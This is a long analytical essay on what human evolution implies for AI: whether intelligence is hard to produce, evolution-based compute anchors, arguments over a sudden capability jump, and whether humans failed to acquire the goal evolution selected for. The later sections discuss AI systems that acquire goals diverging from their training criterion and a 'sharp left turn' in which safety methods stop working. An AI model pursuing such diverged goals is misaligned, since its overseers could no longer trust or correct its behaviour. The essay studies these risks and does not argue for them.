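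The same formula applies to the gap between consecutive hard steps. With four steps in 5 billion years, a given gap has about a 0.5 percent chance of being shorter than 6 million years. Under the model, then, we can be highly confident that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model limits how many hard steps there were but not how hard each one was. A step's difficulty cancels out of the predicted timing, so even a single step could be arbitrarily improbable. If the step from ape to human happened on only one suitable planet in 10^1000, we would still see the same timing.

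Some kinds of luck don't show up in the timing of evolution. Hanson and colleagues, in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), describe "try-once" steps, which either succeed right away or fail for good. In what may be the most relevant example for AI, Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that nervous systems evolve easily, but the first design to appear shuts out the rest, and most designs can never be scaled up to human intelligence. Most planets would then never produce human-level intelligence, and the lucky ones that did would show no unusual delay.

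Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure how improbable the steps were. Their model estimates the average wait for each major transition from the dates of the transitions, correcting for the selection effect. Their prior treated every order of magnitude for the waits as equally likely, up to a limit of 10^10 billion years. In a version with three transitions (life, eukaryotes and intelligence), the prior put 27 percent of its weight on rates that give an Earth-like planet a better than 1 percent chance of reaching intelligence in time. Taking the dates into account reduced that weight to 0.2 percent.

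Much of this result comes from the prior. The dates count against very short waits, but they fit a long wait and a far longer one equally well, so the answer depends on how long a wait the prior allows. If the limit were about 6 billion years, half the posterior probability would fall on chances better than 10 percent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that limit is unrealistically low, because a transition might need a particular combination of many rare events. Their argument seems fair for the origin of life, which had no earlier selection to build on, but it is less clear whether it applies to brains, which selection could improve a little at a time.

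### Late arrival without luck

In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues reject Carter's assumption that nothing in the environment held evolution back. The early Earth's air had almost no oxygen, so neither humans nor some of their necessary predecessors could have lived there. If each stage was possible only once the planet became suitable for it, and then followed fairly quickly, humans would arrive late without any improbable steps.

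They also offer two explanations for why each candidate step appears to have happened only once, which people usually take as a sign that the step was hard. The first is that a step may have happened repeatedly, but the other instances left no trace. Plants and algae owe their photosynthesis to a cell that absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this event was unique. Then they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing independently, some 90 to 140 million years ago. If its three known photosynthetic species had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would have known about them. The second explanation is that the first success can prevent others by occupying the niche or changing the environment. Humans may have done this to other human species, such as the Neanderthals.

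Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but have not falsified it. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) is the most direct reply, and it accepts the delays but keeps the model. Watson adds waiting periods, totalling Δ, during which the next step can't happen. The last of *n* steps then falls on average at (*nT* + Δ)/(*n* + 1), where *T* is the length of the habitable period. If humans appeared 80 percent of the way through a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, the original model fits best with four steps. With 1.5 billion years of delay, the best fit is between two and three. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of the model in which land vertebrates and then intelligence became possible only after oxygen levels rose. This made fast rates more probable, but still put more than 60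 percent of the weight on rates that give intelligence less than one chance in 10^12.

Telescopes may eventually help test these views. Watson expects oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life to be very rare on other planets. Under the alternative view, most planets with life would have them if they stayed habitable long enough. Oxygen alone wouldn't show that life produced it, since some can form without life, but oxygen together with methane would be a strong sign of photosynthesis.

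Most of this dispute doesn't matter for AI, though, because engineers don't have to invent photosynthesis or the eukaryotic cell, or wait for an atmosphere to form. Even if the universe is almost empty because cells with nuclei are extremely rare, getting from a simple brain to a clever one could still be easy. The feasibility inference is weakened only if there is a hard step in the evolution of brains and minds.

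Some researchers do place a hard step in the human line. Watson counts the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals as an unlikely step, on the grounds that nothing obvious prevented a technological species from arising at any time in the last 500 million years. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the two great obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language. In each case, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two had to emerge together. Their argument is partly conjecture. If it is right, symbolic language is a hard step within the human line, where it would most weaken the feasibility inference. However, AI systems avoid that step by learning from text that humans have already written.

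### Crows, elephants and octopuses

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar traits, bears more directly on the evolution of brains. Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they need not find clever animals in other lineages. Under SSA, these animals therefore count as evidence, as bats do.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems of their own, and they use tools and signal to one another visually. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow called Betty who, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

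A second occurrence is strong evidence because it limits how long the average wait can be. If a transition takes a trillion years on average, the chance that it happens again within another 500 million years is about one in 2,000. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model, a second independent origin rules out extremely long waits, but no plausible change in the date of a single origin does. (By their count, multicellular life has arisen more than 40 times.) So it is very unlikely that a hard step lies between the simplest nervous systems and the abilities of a crow.

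Recent work on brains partly supports treating birds and mammals as separate cases. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have about twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. Many scientists had long thought that birds couldn't do much thinking because they lack the six-layered cortex of mammals. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice. They found that neurons with similar roles form at different times and places in the embryo, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved the circuits independently. In the same journal that year, Nikolai Hecker and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. They found close matches between birds and mammals in some types,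 including the neurons that inhibit others, and weaker matches in many of the neurons that excite them. Both groups seem to have inherited a common set of parts and evolved much of the circuitry separately.

The evidence from other intelligent animals is only partly independent, because they all inherited neurons, and perhaps other helpful features that nobody has noticed, from a common ancestor. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which a common ancestor already had. The wormlike ancestor of intelligent animals might have had some obscure feature that was both essential to later intelligence and extremely unlikely to evolve. The lineages also share a planet and its history. For instance, birds and mammals both spread into new niches after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. If intelligence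 required a catastrophe of the right size, crows, elephants and humans all benefited from the same one.

The animals in which intelligence evolved convergently also fall well short of humans. In slides on the subject, Shulman sets out three ways to interpret the cleverness of octopuses, crows and elephants under SSA: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once there are nervous systems; there is a hard step between these animals and us; or the common ancestor's brain was an unusually extensible design, and we see it only because of the selection effect. Observing the animals doesn't settle which is right. The lack of a second human-like species is weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to develop technology may well prevent others from emerging. A crow's methods of solving problems also might not scale up, just as chess programs beat people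 for years without bringing anyone much closer to a machine that could do other things.

Engineers can also check some of these gaps directly, by testing whether artificial neurons work. In 2012, they couldn't check the last gap, from animal-level abilities to human ones. For that gap, the only argument from biology is that it contains at most one hard step.

### The evolution anchor

Some forecasters have also used evolution to estimate how much computing AI would need, as Shulman and Bostrom did in 2012. They put the number of neurons alive at any time at about 10^25, roughly a tenth of them in insects. They estimated that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. They thought that avoiding evolution's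 inefficiencies might reduce this requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but saw no good way to say which.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included a similar figure in a long draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She guessed that all nervous systems together perform about 10^25 operations per second at a typical moment, and multiplied this by the roughly 10^16 seconds for which nervous systems have existed. The result, about 10^41 operations, became known as the evolution anchor. Cotra meant it as something close to an upper bound, because a search on the scale of evolution should work even if nothing cleverer did. Her lowest anchor, the computation one human brain performs as a person grows up, was about 10^24 operations.

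Actual training runs have used far less computation than the upper figure of 10^41 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That count includes the later stages of training as well as the initial learning from text, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The largest models may have used more. To the extent that the models below 10^26 have general intelligence, engineers produced it with less than a million-billionth of the computation that the anchor allowed.

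This shows that Cotra's upper bound was too loose to be much use for predicting dates, though a low result can't prove an upper bound wrong. Her lowest anchor was closer, at about a hundredth of 10^26, but it is based on a single growing brain, which is an odd comparison for a system that reads a large part of what people have written.

The gap also doesn't show that intelligence was easy for evolution to produce. The estimate of 10^41 operations covers one planet, where the search happened to succeed. If only one such planet in a million succeeds, somebody rerunning evolution blindly would have to run the failures too, and would need about 10^47 operations on average. At one planet in 10^1000, they would need 10^1041. The anchor is therefore a limit on what blind search requires only if the Earth wasn't lucky, and the selection effect puts that in doubt. The anchor also leaves out the operations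 needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in, which evolution didn't need.

The 10^26 figure counts only the operations used to train a finished model. It leaves out the failed runs and experiments from which engineers learned how to train it, as well as the work of the evolved brains that wrote the text. The engineers also used gradient descent instead of rerunning evolution with less computation. Their success therefore supports the version of the feasibility inference in which people find their own method, and evolution was only ever indirect evidence for that version.

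These training runs are better evidence of feasibility than human evolution is, because people could have seen the training of large networks fail. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence arises will find that it evolved among their own ancestors, even if that was very unlikely.

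## Does the fast rise of humans predict a sudden jump in AI?

People who agree that engineers can build general intelligence still disagree about whether it will arrive gradually or suddenly, and both sides cite human evolution. They mostly accept the same facts about human history but disagree about why humans rose so fast. If a modest change to ape brains crossed some threshold, a modest change to an AI might cross one too. If natural selection didn't favour the relevant abilities until late, AI should progress more steadily, because its developers select for those abilities all the time. If humans rose because they stopped losing what each generation had learned, that is a reason to expect a jump in AI only if AI development is now losing knowledge in a similar way.

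### The argument from hominids

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of the case for a jump in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He first argues that if each improvement to the brains of hominids (humans and our extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) had been much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed down. By his dates, hominids took about 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million more to evolve into us. He concedes that critics could call these milestones arbitrary, but he thinks brain sizes, tools and throat shapes all suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress.

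Yudkowsky also argues from the energy that brains use, which in humans is about a fifth of the body's total. If extra thinking were of little use, a mutation that let the brain do the same thinking with less tissue should have led to smaller brains. Hominid brains grew instead, so he infers that better mental "algorithms" made additional brain tissue more valuable. He doubts that size alone explains the difference between us and *Australopithecus*, because organs can grow quickly under strong selection and a simple enlargement would have taken much less time.

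He points out that natural selection improved hominid brains from outside, at a pace that didn't depend much on how clever the hominids were. An AI that did AI research would improve itself, and would get better at it as it went. If constant effort produces constant gains, then effort that grows in proportion to ability produces exponential growth. This part of the argument requires only that the returns on improving a mind didn't fall off sharply in hominids and won't in AI, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

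*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the threshold more explicit. It compares intelligence to nuclear fission, in which each neutron releases some average number of new ones. Start with 100 neutrons. If the average is 0.99, about 37 are left after 100 rounds and practically none after 1,000. If it is 1.01, there are about 270 after 100 rounds and two million after 1,000. A tiny difference in uranium may separate the two cases. On this view, hominid brains also improved in small steps, and at some point a small step was enough to open a huge gap in ability.

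Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know what the human threshold was. It could have been communication, abstract thought, a mixture of many abilities that all had to be good enough, or something nobody has considered. They conclude that nobody can tell how close AI is to a threshold. That seems right if there is a threshold, but it also means that they predict a jump without saying when, so a long stretch of smooth progress would be only weak evidence against their prediction.

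### What was evolution selecting for?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the most influential reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He expected a "slow" takeoff, in which world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards.

Christiano argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution wasn't selecting them for it. Designing tools and accumulating knowledge have very little effect on how many offspring a chimpanzee has, so fairly simple changes that would greatly improve those abilities could go unused for millions of years. When circumstances changed and those abilities began to increase reproductive success, selection could spread the changes quickly. Selection also doesn't favor a trait because it will help distant descendants, and it acts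 mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. Reproductive fitness could therefore have improved smoothly throughout, while progress on technology looked like a jump. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise more steadily.

He also put a limit on how strongly the human case can support a threshold. Suppose that, if intelligence improves smoothly, his story about selection has probability *q* of being true. The story predicts a jump like ours, so a jump had at least probability *q* even without a threshold. Observing one can therefore favour a threshold by a factor of at most 1/*q*. If *q* is one third, someone who started at even odds should end up no more than 75 percent confident in a threshold.

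In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published chat, Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage and called this an argument from ignorance. He said it goes from the fact that evolution was different to smoothness as the default, without deriving smoothness from anything. He thought the human case showed something about minds themselves, regardless of what selection was rewarding. Selection for chipping hand-axes and outwitting other people produced brains that could later build a nuclear plant, and it had time to add only a limited number of genes to an ape. So, he argued, there must be small changes to an ape's brain that bring competence in many new areas at once.

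This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which route AI will take. The human case shows that general intelligence can emerge through a sudden jump, but there may also be a more gradual route, and AI developers might follow that one instead. Yudkowsky granted that progress in generality should look at least somewhat different when people are optimizing for it, and that systems like GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were already broader than animals at a similar stage, though shallower.

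Yudkowsky had also conceded part of Christiano's point in his 2013 essay. He accepted that selection on brains probably intensified as hominids did more with them, and that this alone could explain why brain growth seemed to speed up. But a new mutation that gives its carriers a small advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the population. A 1 percent advantage gives it a 1 in 50 chance, and a 0.01 percent advantage gives it a 1 in 5,000 chance. If successive improvements to the brain had brought smaller and smaller advantages, most would have died out. Yudkowsky therefore thought stronger selection couldn't reconcile steeply falling returns with the apparent speedup, unless small mental advantages greatly increased reproduction for some other reason, such as everyone wanting the cleverest mate.

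### Would simple changes have given other animals culture?

Christiano's argument assumes that evolution overlooked something simple. The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this assumption in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, concentrating on culture because so much intellectual work consists of absorbing and extending what other people know. He asked why chimpanzees, which have good memories and good social skills, have nothing close to human language or teaching. He considered three explanations and gave each a rough probability of being the most important:

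- Advanced cultural skills aren't very useful to animals that lack near-human general and social abilities (40 percent).
- They would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour them (45 percent).
- They are too complex for such animals to acquire (15 percent).

Christiano's account fits well only with the explanation in which selection fails to favour useful skills. If culture is of little use without other abilities, its value may rise abruptly once they are in place, even for a developer who has aimed at usefulness from the start. Ngo cites modelling by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each generation copies a skill successfully with probability *p*, the skill survives for 1/(1 − *p*) generations on average, which is 10 when *p* is 90 percent, 20 when it is 95 percent, and 100 when it is 99 percent. A slow, steady improvement in copying would thus produce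 a sudden increase in how much culture a group can accumulate.

Ngo found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills, which supports Christiano's view. But chimpanzees also show some altruism, which counts against it. Altruism faces the same obstacle as teaching, because the helper is left worse off. If selection produced altruism anyway, it is harder to see why it would not have produced the beginnings of culture, had they been valuable.

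Even if evolution missed something simple, AI developers might do the same. Ngo notes, for example, that the field dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. He adds that people don't design the details of a neural network, so they may not notice which details matter. They may also have to train on whatever is easy to measure and hope the skills carry over. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. Christiano's reply works best if both are true. But Ngo said the exercise moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because so many other considerations matter.

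### Learning lost at death

In 2022 Soares coined the term "sharp left turn" for a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that had kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. He used the human case to explain it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that the jump in human abilities had a specific cause that AI development doesn't share.

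In most species, he argued, nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only genes carry information from one generation to the next, and selection changes them very slowly. Humans used culture to pass on some of what they had learned, so knowledge accumulated across generations. This didn't require their brains to become suddenly better at learning.

Pope roughly estimates how much difference this would make. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the lasting stock of culture, that is still about 120,000 updates for each step of evolution, so he puts cultural progress at roughly 100,000 times the speed of biological evolution. He counts a brain update and a step of evolution as equally informative,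 which he thinks is conservative because the brain's way of learning is probably better.

On this account, evolution works like a developer who trains billions of short-lived learners, deletes them all, and then makes one small adjustment to the design. AI developers instead put most of their computing into training a few large models, and they settle many design choices beforehand with little computing. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

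Developers do often start a new model from scratch, which wastes the computation that went into the old ones. Pope replies that there is little to recover, because each leading model uses far more computation than its predecessor. If every model used four times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only a third as much as the newest. Computation has grown less regularly than that, since some of 2026's leading models needed fewer than 10^26 operations. But even if ten models in a row had used the same amount, perfect reuse would give the tenth only ten times as much, far less than 100,000 times.

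Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AIs could speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do, or they could seek out new training data for themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, also attributes the human jump to culture, but describes symbolic language and cumulative technology as steps from zero to one, which can happen only once. A later mind could have much better physics than ours but couldn't repeat the move from no physics to some. He also points out that the jump came long after the split from chimpanzees, since the first humans presumably had much the same potential as people today but no science to learn.

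Yudkowsky considered this argument in 2013. He was willing to believe that human communication involved crossing a one-time threshold, but he doubted that we are most of the way across it. People can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another or duplicate their best scientists, but an AI might be able to do both. He also asked why the printing press should have made such a difference if speech and writing had already brought most of the gain. He added that every invention in a sense happens only once, which is no reason to expect inventions to stop.

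### How well do we understand what happened?

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, disputes this history. Animals already pass on a good deal of what they learn or build. Their young imitate them, mothers influence offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the cortex respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which looks useful for learning by imitation. If animals could pass on knowledge long before humans existed, and doing more of it would have brought such enormous gains, it is strange that no earlier species did.

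His objection greatly changes Pope's figures. If our ancestors already retained one part in a million of what they learned, or about 1,200 updates per generation, moving to one part in 10,000 would have been a 100-fold speedup instead of a 100,000-fold one. A reader replied under Kulveit's post that none of these channels can carry much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. That may well be true, but then language was the decisive change, and we know little about how it began.

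The archaeological evidence also fits poorly with a simple version of the cultural account. If culture moves 100,000 times faster than evolution, each 20-year generation should bring as much change as two million years of biological evolution. Yet Paige and Perreault found that by about 600,000 years ago, some tools were clearly too complex for one person to invent, and nobody farmed for most of the 30,000 generations that followed. Either people retained far less than one part in 10,000 for most of that time, or cultural progress depended on something else that was still missing. Pope can accept the first possibility, but then the bottleneck opened gradually, and he would still have to explain why progress eventually became so fast.

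Kulveit sketches an alternative in which culture took off once ideas could spread from brain to brain faster than they died out. Ideas then evolved in their own right, which led to discoveries such as fire, trade and better ways to communicate. To show how sudden this could have been, he imagines a world in which reciting a particular 128-bit string casts a spell that raises the speaker's evolutionary fitness by 50 percent. Animals in that world might have had ample capacity to pass on the string for millions of years before any of them came across it. If real culture began in a similar way, the human case would be a better precedent for a jump in AI than Pope allows.

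Anthropologists haven't settled the matter either. Stout and Hecht (2017) say it is controversial whether any other animal has cumulative culture, although everyone agrees that none approaches ours. They report that some explanations attribute human culture mainly to the evolution of more intelligent individuals. If these are correct, the brain changes that Yudkowsky emphasises made the culture possible, and his account and the cultural one describe different stages of the same process.

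### Does an explained case still count as evidence?

Pope concludes from his account that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI. He imagines a carmaker whose cars explode because its owners used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers would learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

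Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that explaining why humans rose quickly doesn't stop that rise from being evidence about AI. If civilization had instead developed through millions of years of slow, steady gains, he argued, people would surely be less inclined to expect a jump in AI, so the rapid rise that did happen must be at least weak evidence for one. He also thought that AIs doing AI research, or gathering their own training data, would be very much like humans using culture to train other humans.

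Pope replied that a species with human-like learning and culture was almost certain to rise suddenly, whether or not optimizers in general tend to produce jumps. On that view, our own rise is not evidence that they do. He considered Mowshowitz's alternative history close to impossible, and said that seeing it would have contradicted his whole understanding of how optimizers gain abilities. He saw a low resemblance to human culture in AIs that do research and a moderate one in AIs that find their own data.

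Both positions are consistent, and the difference between them depends on how sure someone is of the cultural explanation. Suppose the human jump was certain if there is a general tendency towards jumps. Suppose also that, without such a tendency, the jump was certain if Pope's explanation is right and had a 20 percent chance if it is wrong. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the explanation should then raise their probability of a general tendency from 50 percent to about 52 percent because of the human case. Someone who is 50 percent sure, perhaps because of Kulveit's objections, should raise it to about 63 percent. Calling the human case "no evidence" is therefore too strong unless the explanation is certain, but the case doesn't justify a confident forecast either.

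Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, reviewed the dispute in January 2025 and focused less on evolution than on what lets a process keep discovering things without a teacher. Such a process has to generate new ideas, select the good ones, and build on them. Human science does this, and so did AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Language models had by then mostly absorbed the results of human discovery. On this view, a jump could come when AI systems can carry out the whole process themselves across many fields. In an earlier exchange, Pope had stressed that such a system must be able to tell its good work from its bad. That is easy in board games and mathematical proofs, which have clear rules for success, and much harder in engineering or military strategy.

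### The record to late 2026

When these arguments began, nobody had a long series of measurements to compare them with. The research group Epoch AI now combines many AI tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174, which *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 described as above the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, so the gain equaled about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Within about a week, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

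Nothing in this record resembles the human jump as Pope describes it, a speed-up of 100,000 times that would fit a year of progress into about five minutes. The record is also evidence against the idea that an AI must pass suddenly from well below human ability to well above it, since models have been moving through the human range on one test after another for years. Vinding notes that in chess, an early example, computers took more than four decades to get from beating novices to beating the world champion.

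The index is consistent with both Christiano's and Pope's accounts, because both predict fairly smooth progress under present methods. Their predictions would differ if developers changed those methods. A model's parameters usually stay fixed while people are using it, so much of what it works out in one conversation is lost before the next. Kulveit cited this in 2023 as an example of obvious inefficiency, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention long-term memory and continuous learning as possible missing pieces. If fixing the problem produced a large jump, AI would turn out to have had a bottleneck similar to the one Pope thought was unique to evolution. If progress stayed on trend after the fix, his claim that AI has no such source of sudden gains would look stronger.

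The threshold view loses a little support with every year of smooth progress. Someone who gave it a 50 percent chance, and thought the threshold equally likely to lie in any of five stretches of future progress, should lower that chance to about 38 percent after two stretches with no jump. A smooth index of ability isn't a reason to go much further, because ability can rise smoothly while what it makes possible changes suddenly. A chart of hominid brain volume would also have been fairly smooth, and nobody could have predicted the moon landings from it.

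The November result could be an early sign of the feedback that both Yudkowsky and Pope describe, since AI systems already write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of their research. It could also be ordinary scatter around a trend, since some releases are bound to land above the line. A series of releases that pulled further and further ahead of the old trend would be hard to explain as scatter, but the cause could still be either a threshold in the design of minds or just more research.

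## Did humans fail to acquire the goal that evolution selected for?

The goal inference starts from the premise that evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, yet people want other things. It then extends this from humans to AI. People often argue about these two parts together. After getting a lot of pushback on the premise, Soares asked for a clearer separation in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He conceded that there was more room to argue about what the premise means for AI. He hoped everyone could at least agree that people trade fitness off against other things, but that has turned out to be controversial too.

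### The argument in its original wording

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the argument is item 16 of his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argues that training a system very hard on an exact criterion doesn't make it keep pursuing that criterion as a goal when conditions change. His evidence is human evolution, "the only case we know about", which selected for inclusive genetic fitness but produced humans who "don't explicitly pursue" it. He also sees theoretical reasons to expect the same result again, because a search with limited resources will find some way of scoring well before it finds a system that wants to score well.

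In item 21 he adds a reason why abilities should survive a distribution shift better than goals do. Training corrects false beliefs because they produce bad predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that happens to produce good behaviour throughout training, even if that goal would produce terrible behaviour elsewhere. On his account, this is why human abilities extended to Moon landings while our connection with fitness weakened.

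Chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses food to make the argument. Our ancestors evolved a liking for sugar and fat because eating sweet and fatty things kept them alive in their environment. That liking led their descendants to invent ice cream, and then sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what had helped them became a big one when technology improved. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the chapter, he and Yudkowsky explain that selection produced a liking for taste because genes that connect a sweet sensation to an existing reward system are much easier to find than genes that build a concept of nutrition. They also mention beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible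 leaks that experimenters have made silent.

Item 16, read narrowly, needs only a single counterexample. The book makes a much stronger claim, that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The example of sucralose alone can't show that the probability is that low.

It helps to ask what people would be like if they had acquired the goal. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay from 2007, Yudkowsky describes creatures that care only about fitness. They have sex only to reproduce, and they eat because they have worked out that reproduction requires food, so they give up sweets as soon as sweets become harmful. People obviously aren't like this. Neither are squirrels, but a squirrel can't understand fitness, so it could hardly have wanted it. Humans are the more informative case because many of them do understand it, and learning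 about it hasn't made them want it. (Whether our ancestors could have represented fitness while selection was shaping their motives is a question about causes.)

### Was there a target to miss?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI safety, doubts that fitness was ever a target. He thinks selection favours particular traits in particular conditions, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. Dark moths do better in some places and light moths in others. Selection sometimes favours bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote, and sometimes bacteria that make neither. If selection favours opposite traits in different conditions, it is hard to see what single goal a creature could have acquired from it.

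Defenders of the argument reply that the opposite traits have one explanation. Moths get darker where dark moths leave more offspring and lighter where light ones do, so anyone who knows what helps moths reproduce can predict which colour will spread. If a breeder picked a colour at random and kept only moths of that colour, it would make more sense to call colour the target. Similarly, a Go program may learn a tactic that beats weak opponents and drop it once its opponents improve, even though it is rewarded for winning throughout. Sotala answers that the program's training always pushes it towards winning, whereas selection gave humans a mixture of motives, some close to reproduction, such as wanting children, and others far from it, such as wanting to make art.

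The defenders seem right that reproduction explains the pattern, but the argument doesn't depend on whether they are. Sotala accepts a weaker version that needs no fixed target, in which a process can produce a motive because of the motive's effects, and the motive can persist after those effects have changed. He objects to the stronger claim that human behaviour has become unrecognizable. People still want food, sex, status, company and children. We can understand the motives of Homer's characters, and an ancient Greek would probably have cheered the doctors who eradicated smallpox. Sotala suggests that if an AI's goals carried over to new conditions in this way, we would generally be happy with the result.

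Homer's characters resemble us because they had the same kind of brain, and their goals, like ours, differed from genetic fitness, the criterion evolution selected for. The resemblance is evidence that goals can stay fairly stable through a distribution shift as large as the one between Homer's world and ours. That would reassure AI developers only if their system already had the right goals, which good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee.

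*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post from January 2026, raises a different objection, about what a gene is. A gene can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, which is whatever passes a trait from parent to child. An organism could easily pack extra copies of its DNA into every cell, but selection doesn't favour this because it produces no more organisms with its traits. So selection acts on genes in the hereditary sense. Yudkowsky and Soares had allowed that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but doubted that they care about genes. According to the post, passing on traits is what spreading one's genes consists of, and since most people want a future with many people like themselves in it, most are at least partly aligned with what evolution selected for.

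Some of the examples meant to show that humans failed to acquire evolution's goal are weaker because they depend on how fitness is defined. Soares asked whether parents would protest if their children moved to silicon and gave up their genomes, and he expected most parents to go on loving them. Those parents would be indifferent to a total loss of fitness if fitness means copies of DNA, but the silicon children might count as a success if it means the inheritance of traits.

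Still, wanting descendants like oneself is different from wanting as many as possible. A couple who want two children, have them, and then use contraception for twenty years have satisfied their desire but passed up a large gain in fitness. The fairest short description is probably one reader's comment under the post that people do much better than chance at reproducing but much worse than the optimum, and that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation.

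### Eight billion people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), Jacob Cannell argued that the human case is a spectacular success. He measured fitness by the number of copies of the genes that define a species, and estimated that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He added that if intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproducing, we might have found the ruins of earlier clever species that died out. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because we would also find none if no earlier species had become clever enough to build anything.

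A commenter, TekhneMakre, replied that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. For example, a gene might lower everybody's fertility as it spreads, but its carriers might always leave 5 percent more offspring than non-carriers. The gene will keep spreading until everyone has it, even if the population is shrinking towards extinction by then. Cannell thought it absurd to count such a gene as a success, and pointed out that selection between groups works against it. TekhneMakre thought that selection between groups was far weaker than selection within them.

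TekhneMakre has the better case on this point. Human evolution selected mostly for success relative to others in the same population, and a large population is at most a by-product.

Even if we accept Cannell's measure, we can't tell from the number of people alive what those people want. They farmed because they were hungry and developed medicine because they feared death and loved their families, and farming and medicine also increased the population. Similarly, an employee who cares only about money may make a firm rich for years. To learn what the employee wants, we would have to see what they do when their interests conflict with the firm's.

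The two continued the argument in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), where TekhneMakre listed signs that human interests have diverged from genetic fitness. Few men are keen to donate sperm, though it could give them many more genetic children with little effort, and huge numbers of people deliberately avoid pregnancy when they could raise the child. Cannell replied that some men have gone to great lengths to father children by donation, in a few cases committing serious crimes. He also said that in many species only a small minority of individuals reproduce, so individual failures are normal. TekhneMakre agreed that a few people do seem to pursue fitness, but said the argument is about what people want, so an animal that tries to mate and fails is different from a person who could easily have children and doesn't want any.

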